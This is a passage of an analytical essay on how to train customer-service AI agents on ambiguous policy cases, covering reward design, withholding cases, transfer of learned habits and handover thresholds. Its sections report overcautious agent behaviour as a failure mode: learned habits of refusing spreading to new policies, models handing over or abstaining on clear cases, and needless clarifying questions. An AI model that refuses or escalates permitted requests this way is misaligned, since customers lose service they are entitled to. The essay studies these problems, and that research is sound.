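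Outside customer service, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models in one of five simulated environments at a time, including an online shop, a search task and a household (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*). The three-billion-parameter model improved by about 51 points on average in the environment it had trained in and by 3.32 in the others. The seven-billion-parameter model improved by about 41 points and 3.44 points, respectively.

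In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on household tasks raised its success on them by 47.2 points but cut its success in a simulated online shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. The drop was smaller, from 38.3% to 30.5%, for a copy that had first imitated examples from several environments, including the shop. Neither an environment's realism nor its textual similarity to the new one did much to explain which training carried over best. If the same is true of policies, a developer can't assume that a rule learned from the airline's clause will apply only to similar-looking clauses.

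In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested rules of conduct separately from the ability to do the work. They trained a small Llama model to operate customer-records software by imitating GPT-5.2. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 followed safety requirements, such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses, and in the other it ignored them. They measured how far the Llama model's actions departed from GPT-5.2's.

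| Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Ignores them | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The student learned both versions about equally well on the tasks it practised. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% with the careful teacher and by 7% with the careless one. Slutzky and colleagues argue that this difference is partly inherent in safety requirements, because a small change in the task can require a large change in how to do it safely. They prove a version of this claim for a simple class of control problems, under technical conditions.

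A rule such as "no certificate unless the booking changes" also depends on details of the case, so these results suggest that an agent would not reproduce it precisely under another company's policy. They don't show that the agent would stop applying the rule, because the error measures any departure from the teacher. It would rise if the student omitted warnings that were due or gave warnings that weren't.

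### Weak skills and strong habits

Even if useful skills hardly carry over to unseen policies, three features of the evidence count against concluding that bad habits won't either. That conclusion has some support, since skills and habits are both changes to the same parameters, and the modest results on tool failures point that way.

To score on a bank case, an agent has to find the right document, apply it and make every change correctly. If it finds the document in only 4% of cases, it can't score above 4%, whatever else it carried over from the airline. Refusing takes a single decision and no tool call. A habit of refusing may even be more visible when the agent fails to find the document, because an agent that has found no rule permitting a request is in much the same position as one whose policy contains no such rule, and the habit would apply to both.

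Averages also hide effects that cancel out. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, training the larger model on the search task raised its score in the online shop by 18.48 points, while training it in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered that score by 18.34 points. The average change is only 0.07 points, even though both kinds of training changed the agent's behaviour in the shop a great deal.

The BabyAI result is an example of a learned habit carrying over to an environment where it does harm. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. The shop provides no such list, and the agent's score there fell from 28.59 to 10.25. In BabyAI the habit had been harmless, even efficient. The same training improved the three-billion-parameter model's score in the shop from 15.30 to 28.36. A developer could not have predicted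 the damage from the training environment alone.

The drops in performance that Liu and colleagues report are weaker evidence, since a model can also do worse because it has forgotten something. But they found that adding irrelevant details to the descriptions of the household during training raised the later score in the shop from 15.2% to 23.8%. They attribute the gain to the agent relying less on patterns peculiar to one environment.

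Weak transfer of skill is therefore weak evidence about dispositions. It is better evidence about exact rules, which an agent has to recognise and apply correctly in a new text. The agent has to match a clause to refuse the sofa buyer, and see a resemblance between two clauses to refuse the lamp buyer. It needs to do neither to refuse the customer on holiday, and the experiments on sycophancy and political slant suggest that this sort of lesson spreads most easily, at least under supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes mainly from the goblins, BabyAI and an artificial demonstration with Alice and Bob.

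No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on arbitrarily resolved policy cases and then tested it on unseen policies, so the evidence for transfer is indirect. The nearest work is *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which added controlled policy gaps to an existing benchmark for agents that use tools. Its agent receives corrective feedback during testing before deployment and records what it learns about the policy in a written memory, organised by tool. Earlier memory methods, which do not question the policy text, almost never succeeded on the cases with gaps. *PolicyBank* closed as much as 82% of the distance to a human who supplied the intended reading.

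Feedback on gray-zone cases can thus teach an agent a consistent interpretation. But unlike an arbitrary resolution, which is a guess, this feedback reflected what the policy was supposed to require. The lessons were also in a text that the operator could read, and could delete before giving the agent another company's policy.

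## Leaving gray-zone cases out of training

A developer can avoid teaching an agent an arbitrary answer to a case like Ethan Martin's in three ways. They can drop the case, so the agent never trains on it. They can mask the decision by keeping the conversation but not grading whether Martin gets a certificate. Or they can give equal reward, with full marks for either a refusal or a $150 certificate and nothing for any outcome that no reading of the policy allows.

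| Form of withholding | What the case still teaches | What it no longer teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Nothing | Anything, including the parts that the policy does decide |
| Masking | How to find the booking and check the delay, membership and number of passengers | That a $200 certificate or an unrequested change of flights is wrong |
| Equal reward | Which outcomes are indefensible and, with extra scores, how to check facts and explain the decision | Which reading of the clause to prefer |

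Dropping is the cheapest, but it wastes material, because most of what happens in each conversation is not in dispute.

Masking is easy in supervised fine-tuning, because training programs already skip the customer's words and the tools' output. The developer only has to extend the mask to the agent's decision and any reasoning that leads up to it, since training on a sentence such as "the clause requires a change first" is enough to teach the strict reading. Masked text still influences training, because the model learns to produce later text given everything before it. Cutting the conversation off just before the agent starts to weigh the clause is therefore safer than masking a few words in the middle.

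### Why equal reward can be neutral

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at Martin's case, refusing in five and giving the $150 certificate in three. GRPO compares the attempts with one another. If the gold answer is the certificate, each attempt that gives it gets an advantage of 1.29 and each refusal gets −0.77. If the gold answer is a refusal, the signs are reversed. If both answers earn the same full reward, every advantage is 0, however the attempts are split between them, so the attempts don't push the agent towards either reading.

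Developers usually see it as a waste when every attempt in a group gets the same score. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct grader, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out. *JURY-RL* (2026), which trains models without answer keys, warns that giving every attempt zero when a check is inconclusive stalls learning on that problem, but in a gray-zone case the developer wants learning to stall.

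Rewarding each attempt by coin toss is not a safe substitute for leaving the case out. Random rewards still produce advantages. These cancel out on average, but some researchers think GRPO's limits on the size of each update let answers that were already common gain more than rare ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on this as conflicting.

Equal reward also has no good equivalent in supervised fine-tuning. A developer could write two conversations for Martin, one in which he gets a certificate and one in which he doesn't, but the model would learn to give each answer half the time. An agent that had refused in 90% of attempts would move towards refusing in 50%, and customers in the same position would get different answers by chance.

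In question answering, some developers already train models on several correct answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) rewards a model for covering more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, and notes that such sets of answers arise naturally when annotators disagree. *A²Search* (2025) uses a similar reward. These rewards suit replies that can list more than one answer, but an airline has to either pay Martin or refuse.

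Equal reward is neutral only if the agent carries out both answers equally well. Suppose one of the three payments is for $50 instead of $150, a mistake that Mistral made in Cao's runs. The seven successful attempts then have an advantage of 0.38 each, and the failed one has −2.65. The advantages total 1.89 for the five refusals and −1.89 for the three payments, so the agent learns to refuse more often. Refusals are easier to get right, so equal reward will tend to favor them until the agent reliably issues correct certificates.

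### Grading the facts and the explanation

Since the agent earns the same reward whichever outcome it chooses, the developer can add scores for other things. One score could reward the agent for looking up the delay, the membership level and the number of passengers. Another could reward it for telling Martin that the policy doesn't cover customers who keep their booking, and withhold the point if it says compensation is "only available" with a change. A program can check the tool calls, but a person or a second model has to judge the explanation.

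These scores can still influence the disputed choice. Cao points out that an agent that reads the clause strictly doesn't need to check Martin's membership, because the answer is no either way. Suppose four of eight attempts make the check. Three of those four pay, and one of the other four does. If the agent gets a point for checking, the attempts that checked have an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The payments then have a combined advantage of 2 and the refusals −2, so the agent learns to pay more often even though nobody graded the payment.

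Giving the extra score a small weight doesn't solve this. If checking the facts adds only 0.01 to the reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the advantages back up to 1 and −1. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, this reward was the main difference between the attempts. With weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks. Leaving out the division restored normal performance. The same arithmetic applies to Martin's groups, although their attempts would all have succeeded rather than failed.

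A developer can avoid both problems by comparing payments only with other payments and refusals only with other refusals. Advantages add up to zero within each set, so the $50 mistake and the membership check would have little effect on the balance between paying and refusing. The agent would still learn to pay the right amount and check the facts. This follows from the arithmetic but would need testing on a real agent.

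How the developer combines several scores also matters. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that when two attempts are compared on two scores, standard GRPO gives the better attempt the same advantage whether it is ahead on one score or both. They scale each score separately before adding them, so an attempt that is ahead on both gets twice the advantage of one that is ahead on only one. They also found that models tend to pursue whichever score is easier to earn, even when the harder one has more weight. An agent can call a policy unclear without looking anything up, so it makes sense to give credit for the explanation only if the agent has checked the facts. In the *GDPO* experiments, conditions of this kind worked better than larger weights.

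### Finding the cases

All three forms require the developer to know which cases are gray. One way to find them is to ask several people and see whether they disagree. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did this in *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's collection of rated chatbot answers. At least three people rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more rated it if those ratings were more than two points apart. The researchers then removed every pair of answers in which the ratings of either answer still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

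The NVIDIA team set the limit at two points partly because people can differ in taste without misunderstanding the task. Zhang and colleagues classed 24% of pairs as diverging, a figure that includes removed pairs. Even if every removed pair was diverging, more than half of the diverging pairs stayed in the data. When up to five people had rated an answer, the NVIDIA team also kept only the three ratings closest to each other, so the data could show agreement on an answer that had divided five people.

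Disagreement can also come from mistakes. In their analysis of HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the answers, such as false statements, played a part in 24% of the pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged. A filter that removes every disputed case would also discard clear cases that somebody misread. It would miss gray-zone cases whenever all the annotators had the same habit, such as refusing whatever the handbook doesn't mention. And it can't work on a benchmark where one person wrote each gold answer.

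*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) observes that filters of this kind assume each item has one true answer, which disagreement has obscured. Gray-zone cases have no such answer, so using more annotators or training the annotators more clearly won't reveal one, though removing the cases can still be right.

Developers can also look for cases on which models disagree. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and serving a company's interests. They checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. Judges found fault with all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and in 5.1% of those on which the five models disagreed. Looking more closely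 at such requests, the researchers found principles in the specification that contradicted each other or allowed several interpretations.

For 17.9% of the requests that divided the models, the judges accepted all five answers. These requests are the closest to gray-zone cases, but the judges were three language models, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on the same software tasks, treats disagreement between models as a strong reason to look closer and agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that even nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

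The two certificate cases show how a search for splits can fail. In Noah Muller's case, ten of the 12 runs issued no certificate, but four of those ten ended before the agent reached the decision, so the count may make the policy look clearer than it is. Tool errors and wrong amounts can have the opposite effect, making models seem to disagree about a policy they interpret the same way.

A third option is to read the policy for gaps before running any agent, as Cao did. Most of the gaps Cao found this way never showed up in a failed run. Reading also turns up gaps that don't matter in practice because the software closes them. The results depend on the reader, since anyone who mentally adds "only" to the delay clause will miss the gap there.

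These methods work best together. Disagreement among people or models can show a developer which cases to check. Somebody can then read the relevant clause and decide whether each case is gray, mislabeled or just hard. Removing every case that causes disagreement would be a mistake, because hard but clear cases are often the most useful for training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on just 61 examples, all of which it had previously answered inconsistently, did about as well as one fine-tuned on roughly 100 times as many. But selecting cases that a model answers inconsistently also tends to keep the gray ones, so somebody still has to check them against the policy.

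### Why asking one model is not enough

Asking one capable model whether the policy settles each case would be much cheaper. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested the closely related ability to tell which conditions a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgment. An automated verifier needs this ability to check an agent's actions. For example, a program can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three days, but not whether the conflict was material.

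Rhodes gave 832 such conditions to Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. On obvious examples, the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o called 41 of these conditions checkable, and Llama 145.

A developer can't fix this by choosing the most cautious model. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of the four models on the regulatory texts, where it wrongly called 1% of the judgment conditions checkable. But it had the highest rate, 71%, on the rules of a working credit agent, which are the closest to an operator policy. The other three models also made this error more often on the agent's rules, so even a unanimous vote was less reliable there: when all four called a condition checkable, they were right 83% of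 the time, compared with 97% on the regulatory texts.

The models' answers also depended on wording. When Rhodes put disputed conditions into neutral templates that didn't change their meaning, Opus reversed its label for 33% of them and GPT-4o for 44%, compared with 5% and 7% for undisputed ones. With more detailed instructions and worked examples, the models agreed on 71 conditions they had disagreed on before. The agreed label was right for only 57.7% of these, compared with 88.8% of the conditions they had agreed on without this help.

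The study is limited as evidence about confidence. Rhodes's instructions didn't allow the models to hedge, so they had to give definite labels. Another language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory texts, and Rhodes concedes that some conditions are truly gray. A question that needs judgment isn't necessarily undecided, since it may have a single defensible answer. But a filter that asks a model for a yes or no also forces a definite answer, which doesn't show that another model would agree.

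Asking the same model several times may not help either. GPT-5 refused Muller in all four attempts, but the clause could still be ambiguous even if the model always reads it the same way. In a small test on 20 of the credit agent's conditions, Rhodes found that a model's consistency over five attempts was no better than chance at separating checkable conditions from those that needed judgment.

### The agent will meet these cases anyway

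The main objection to withholding gray-zone cases is that real customers will still ask for certificates without changing their flights. An agent that never trained on such a request has to extrapolate from the clear cases. In the airline's clear cases, every delay certificate comes with a change or cancellation, so the agent may conclude that a certificate requires one. Withholding would then produce the same spurious rule as training on a gold answer that refused Martin.

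*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. In the experiment, agents manage simulated purchasing. Each scenario lists prepared actions, such as orders, and the facts and permissions that each one depends on. Then something changes, such as a manager revoking a permission, and the agent has to withdraw the actions that have lost their support and keep the rest. Some actions have alternative support, meaning that either of two conditions is enough. The agent should keep such an action if only one of its conditions fails.

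Abouzahra fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B on 3,000 scenarios that never included alternative support. Abouzahra also fine-tuned three copies on an enriched set that included it, each with slightly different instructions. All the models' instructions stated the rule about alternative support and gave a worked example. The table compares the fine-tuned models with three general-purpose models that had no such fine-tuning.

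| Test | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Original training set | Enriched training set (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported actions wrongly withdrawn, out of 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0–1 |
| Actions correctly withdrawn when a permission they depended on ended, out of 55 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 26–41 |
| Actions with independent permission correctly kept, out of 18 | 14 | 6 | 15 | 12 | 6–9 |
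| Forbidden combinations correctly limited, first set, out of 19 | 5 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Forbidden combinations correctly limited, second set, out of 21 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 0–6 |

The model trained without examples of alternative support withdrew 26 of the 34 actions it should have kept, even though its instructions included the rule. It had apparently learned to withdraw an action whenever any condition failed. This error was hard to see in its overall results because it still matched the correct decisions 84% of the time in this group of scenarios. The general-purpose models made none of these wrongful withdrawals, but that is less impressive because they hardly ever withdrew anything.

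The last two rows concern a rule that neither training set covered. The policy forbids carrying out certain actions together in full, so the agent should limit the last one. The fine-tuned models limited it much less often than the larger general-purpose models, and mostly less often than the untuned 3B model. One of the enriched models carried out the last action in full in 39 of the 40 cases. Leaving cases out of training can therefore make an agent too permissive as well as too strict.

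Adding cases didn't always work, though. The enriched set included permissions that end when a manager's authority ends and permissions that don't. The models trained on it got better at withdrawing actions that relied on the first kind of permission but worse at keeping actions that relied on the second. All four fine-tuned models also reported none of the illegitimate events they should have reported. About a quarter of their training steps contained such a report, so missing examples can't explain that failure.

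Abouzahra cautions that each version had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown, and that the enriched set changed several things at once, including how often problems were later repaired. The fine-tuned models also ran with 8-bit rather than 4-bit quantization, which weakens comparisons with the general-purpose models but not among the fine-tuned ones. Abouzahra doubts that chance explains a gap of at least 25 actions out of 34, and two earlier models trained on the original kind of scenario made the same error 15 and 16 times. I see no reason to disagree, but the experiment can't isolate which change closed the gap.

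All these test cases had correct answers, and Abouzahra states that the experiment included no ambiguous policies. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when training leaves out a kind of case, but it can't show whether an arbitrary answer would have been better or worse than none. It does support the objection that an agent fills such gaps with rules from neighboring cases, even when its instructions contradict those rules. Adding cases with the right answer fixed the problem for alternative support, but that can't be done for Martin, because the policy doesn't supply a right answer.

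A developer can still add clear cases that resemble the ones left out. Abouzahra suggests matched pairs that look alike but require opposite decisions. For the delay clause, a pair could include two customers who keep their bookings with other companies, one whose policy plainly grants them a voucher and one whose policy plainly refuses it. The agent would then have less reason to treat keeping a booking as grounds for refusal at every company.

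### When withholding is the better choice

If the operator can say what it wants, it should decide the gray-zone case, and the developer can then train on the case with an answer that the policy supports. Leaving the case out makes more sense when nobody with authority has decided yet, or when a developer trains one agent for many companies. In the second situation, even an answer that an airline approved might teach the agent a habit that a bookshop doesn't want.

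Leaving a case out also works better when there are clear cases on both sides of the gap. If refusal is the right answer in all the neighboring cases, an agent trained without Martin's case will probably refuse him. Rewarding both answers equally won't correct that, because it doesn't push the agent toward either one. Where a wrong decision would be harmful or hard to reverse, the agent needs an alternative to guessing, such as passing the case to a human.

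For reinforcement learning, the most useful option is to reward all defensible outcomes equally, if the developer can list them and compare attempts separately within each outcome. For supervised fine-tuning, cutting the conversation before the decision preserves most of its training value. Dropping the whole case is reasonable when plenty of other cases teach the same skills.

Whichever form they choose, developers can keep the withheld cases to test the agent. If an agent refused customers like Martin in half its attempts before training and in 95% afterwards, it has learned a rule about them from other cases. The developer can then look for the clear cases that led to the rule before deploying the agent.

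## Training the agent to express uncertainty or hand the case over

When a customer like Ethan Martin writes in, the agent has four alternatives to picking one reading of the delay clause and presenting it as the rule. They differ in who decides and in what each can settle.

| Behavior | Who decides | What it can settle | In Martin's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding while admitting that the policy is unclear | The agent | Nothing, but the customer learns that the decision is open to challenge | The agent refuses and adds that the policy doesn't mention customers who keep their booking |
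| Asking the customer | The agent | Missing facts and unclear wishes | The agent finds out whether Martin would like another flight |
| Asking the operator | The agent, using the operator's answer | What the policy means | A supervisor tells the agent whether a certificate requires a change |
| Handover | A human employee | This one case | An employee pays or refuses |

A customer's answer can't close any of Cao's five kinds of gap. For example, customers can tell the agent when they booked, but not when the airline starts counting its 24 hours. An answer can still show that a gap doesn't affect the case. If Martin says he wants another flight, both readings of the clause allow the certificate.

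*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agents that work alongside staff, distinguishes asking a colleague a question from handing over the case. An agent can ask a human a short question in the middle of a task, with fixed options and a default in case nobody replies in time. Or it can decline to decide, give a reason such as a policy conflict, and pass the case on. An answer from the operator can guide the agent with the next customer, while a handover settles only one case. Two employees may also decide a handed-over case differently, for the same reasons that the people who write training cases do.

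The airline's own rule on handovers is also unclear. It requires the agent to transfer requests that "cannot be handled", which Cao points out could mean either requests that are impossible to carry out or requests that the policy forbids. Martin's request is neither impossible nor forbidden, so the rule doesn't cover it under either reading.

### When a handover earns more than a guess

Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 1 when its decision matches the gold answer, −c when it doesn't, and a when it hands the case over. If the agent's decision has a probability p of matching, deciding earns on average

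p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c.

This is greater than a, the reward for a handover, only if

p > (a + c)/(1 + c).

| Reward for a handover (a) | Penalty for a miss (c) | The agent should decide if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.86 |

In the first row, guessing always has a higher expected score than a handover, because even a wild guess might earn a point. If the grader only compares databases, a handover always earns the same score as a flat refusal, so the agent has no reason to prefer the handover.

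An operator can calculate the threshold from its costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent with accurate confidence should decide a case itself if its chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the handover cost to the error cost. Setting a = 0.3 and c = 1 implies that a handover costs 35% as much as an error, or $17.50 of staff time if a wrong decision costs $50.

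Existing models already have their own thresholds for handing over a case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was over 100%, meaning they would hand over most cases even if their predictions were certain to be right.

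Training can correct this if the agent has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. When the researchers fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out the cost calculation, it made almost no mistakes, even in a field it hadn't trained on. But when they withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and only about 84% of its choices were right. No operator policy includes this figure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses a mathematical bound to argue that agents gain more from better estimates of their own success than from a better decision rule.

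### A consistent habit looks like certainty

In the formula, p is the chance of matching the gold answer, which can be high even when the policy leaves the case open. If the case writer gave a certificate to every customer who kept a delayed booking, the agent would learn to expect that answer. Its p would approach 1, and it would issue the certificate instead of handing the case over. If the writer flipped a coin, p would stay near 0.5 and the agent would hand the case over. The reward therefore encourages handovers when arbitrary answers look random, but not when they follow a habit, which is when the agent is most likely to learn a spurious rule.

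Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the share of customers the writer paid and the agent's threshold. If the writer paid 70% of such customers, an agent with a threshold of 0.65 would pay all of them. Raising the penalty to c = 2 would raise the threshold to 0.77, and the agent would hand over all of these cases, although the policy would be just as unclear as before.

GRPO reinforces the habit further. Suppose seven of eight attempts pay Martin, which matches the gold answer, and the eighth hands his case over for a reward of 0.3. The eighth attempt's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had made a wrong decision and earned −1.

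Adjusting the reward to the case's difficulty doesn't help either. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's other attempts succeed: 1 if all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This makes sense in mathematics, where a model that always succeeds has no reason to abstain. In Martin's case, an agent that always succeeds may only have learned what the writer tends to do, and it would lose a point for handing over a case even when the policy's wording justifies doing so.

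The threshold also makes the agent hand over cases that are hard even though the policy is clear. An agent that gets the amount of a certificate right only 60% of the time should perhaps leave the calculation to a human, but it would be wrong for the agent to tell the customer that the policy is unclear.

### Marking the cases, or scoring against many answers

The developer can fix this by marking gray-zone cases and giving full reward for a handover in them. But someone has to decide which cases to mark, and those decisions can be as arbitrary as gold answers. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine sets of test cases about applying written rules. In one set, ShARC, the model must either answer a question about a rule or request more information. Xiao and Cai found two ShARC cases that differ only in an annotation the model can't see. The gold answer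 is "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other.

Alternatively, the developer can collect several people's answers and train the agent to predict how they split. Suppose seven of ten reviewers would pay Martin. The agent states a probability q that a reviewer would pay, and the developer picks a reviewer at random. The score is 1 − (Y − q)², where Y is 1 if that reviewer would pay and 0 otherwise. On average the agent earns

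1 − 0.7(1 − q)² − 0.3q²,

which is highest at q = 0.7. The agent earns 0.79 for stating 0.7 and 0.70 for claiming certainty. If the developer stored only a single gold answer, the certificate, Y would always be 1 and the agent would do best to state 100%. Reward models that predict a range of judgments apply the same idea to the grader.

Calibration, the usual test of confidence, would count the honest agent's answer as a fault. It compares stated confidence with accuracy, so a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70%. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) points out that a model that perfectly predicts how people split looks badly calibrated when it is tested against majority labels. In cases like Martin's, an agent that states 70% for a certificate would match the majority every time, so it would appear 30 points underconfident. A developer who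 corrected this apparent underconfidence would make the agent falsely certain again.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found that training on the spread of labels from a few annotators improved calibration only slightly, and argues that three to five annotators are too few for a model to learn how a crowd would answer. If 70% of possible reviewers would pay Martin, a panel of three would still be unanimous 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³).

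### What trained models have learned

Three recent projects trained models to ask questions or to admit that they couldn't answer, all with cases marked in advance.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used questions that are clear in meaning but lack information needed to answer them, such as a request for the value of x² + y that never defines y. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 examples, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On answerable questions, the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On unanswerable ones, it received 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also correctly explained what was missing.

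Suppose a question has probability u of being unanswerable, and the model would answer it correctly if it were answerable. Under this reward, abstaining with the right explanation earns u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns 1 − u, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when u is above 2/3. With a wrong explanation, u has to be above 87%. The reward therefore favors abstaining at a lower probability u if the model can name the missing information.

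In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model called CIGAsk on questions about financial tables. A user might ask for a company's loss without giving the year when the table covers two. GPT-4o played the user and had access to the intended year. Training rewarded the model for a good final answer and for clarifying questions whose replies made the right answer easier to predict. The model also gained 0.3 for asking for clarification when the user's question was ambiguous, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask in that case or for asking when the question was clear.

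Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, used conversations in which a shopper refers to an item and several items may fit the description. The agent gets 1 point for naming the right item and loses 1 for naming a wrong one. It can ask up to three questions first, and loses 0.1 points for each. Since a right answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, a question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

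| Model | Asked or abstained when it should have | Did so when it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions (Liang and colleagues)** | | |
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% |
| Same, without the penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% |
| Same, trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| **Financial tables (Li and colleagues)** | | |
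| After supervised fine-tuning only | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, based on Qwen | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Same, without the reward for knowing when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk, based on Gemma | 81.3% | 3.1% |
| **Items in a shop (Khebour and Krishnaswamy)** | | |
| Before training | 26.1% | 51.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |

All three methods greatly increased the behavior they rewarded, but Abstain-R1 and the Qwen version of CIGAsk still abstained or asked for clarification needlessly in a fifth to a quarter of clear cases. About 16% of the questions in the financial set are ambiguous. At that share, about 61% of the Qwen version's requests for clarification would have been needless, compared with 17% of the Gemma version's.

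Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2% with training, and Liang and colleagues conclude from this that the model keeps its ability to answer. The same training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about ten percentage points. That is a large reduction for a customer-service agent whose cases are mostly clear.

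In the shop, the untrained seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, told only that it was a shopping assistant, mostly asked whether it should add something to the cart. It earned less than a model that never asked anything (0.486 against 0.584 per case). After training to imitate a program that was given the right item, it earned 0.938. Further reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. In one of five GRPO runs, the model answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more. The researchers' method, which trains only a small module to choose between asking and answering, reached 0.940. However, the model's input included a list of possible items, and in clear cases the list had just one entry, which makes the perfect scores for when to ask less impressive.

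### How closely these tasks resemble a policy dispute

In both the financial and the shopping tasks, the user knows the answer to the agent's question, but Martin doesn't know what the airline meant by its clause. An agent that learned from these tasks to ask the user whenever something is unclear might keep questioning Martin without getting closer to a decision.

Abstain-R1's task is closer to gray-zone cases, because nobody in the conversation can supply the missing information and the model has to identify what is missing. "The question doesn't define y" has much the same form as "the policy doesn't specify whether the booking has to change". But Liang and colleagues exclude questions whose meaning is unclear, and cases are often gray because the meaning of a clause is unclear.

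*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) offers a better model for asking the operator. Each task contains gaps that block the agent's work, and a language model playing a well-informed colleague fills a gap only if the agent asks about it specifically. The score combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking. An agent that asks nothing scores 0. An agent that resolves both gaps in a two-gap task but asks ten questions, only two of them relevant, has 100% recall and 20% precision, and scores 0.33 out of 1.

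In a side test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used moral dilemmas, which come closest to questions without an agreed answer. When asked whom a self-driving car should save, six models handed over between 68% and 100% of the decisions. Even the small Qwen model, which usually preferred to decide, handed over most of them. Models may therefore recognize some disputes without special training, though a choice between lives is a more obvious dilemma than a clause about a $50 certificate.

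### Rules, laws and customer service

*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that apply company policies. The agent chooses among seven actions, including answering, asking the customer for a missing fact, asking for confirmation, handing the case over and refusing. A hidden program determines the right action by checking conditions in order. If the request is forbidden and nobody could approve it, the agent should refuse. Otherwise, if an authorized human could approve the request or has to review it, the agent should hand it over. If neither applies and only the customer can supply a missing value, the agent should ask for it.

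This order is a sensible way to assign cases, but it doesn't cover policies that two people read differently. The researchers removed such cases by having a second model search for readings under which another action would be right, and discarding any case where it found a convincing one.

The researchers also tested whether training on one kind of decision helps with others. Examples aimed at two boundaries between actions raised accuracy at those boundaries by 17.5 and 20 percentage points compared with the same amount of random training data. At a third boundary, which the examples didn't cover, the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 12.6. An agent that has learned to hand over disputes about delay certificates may therefore not hand over disputes about upgrades.

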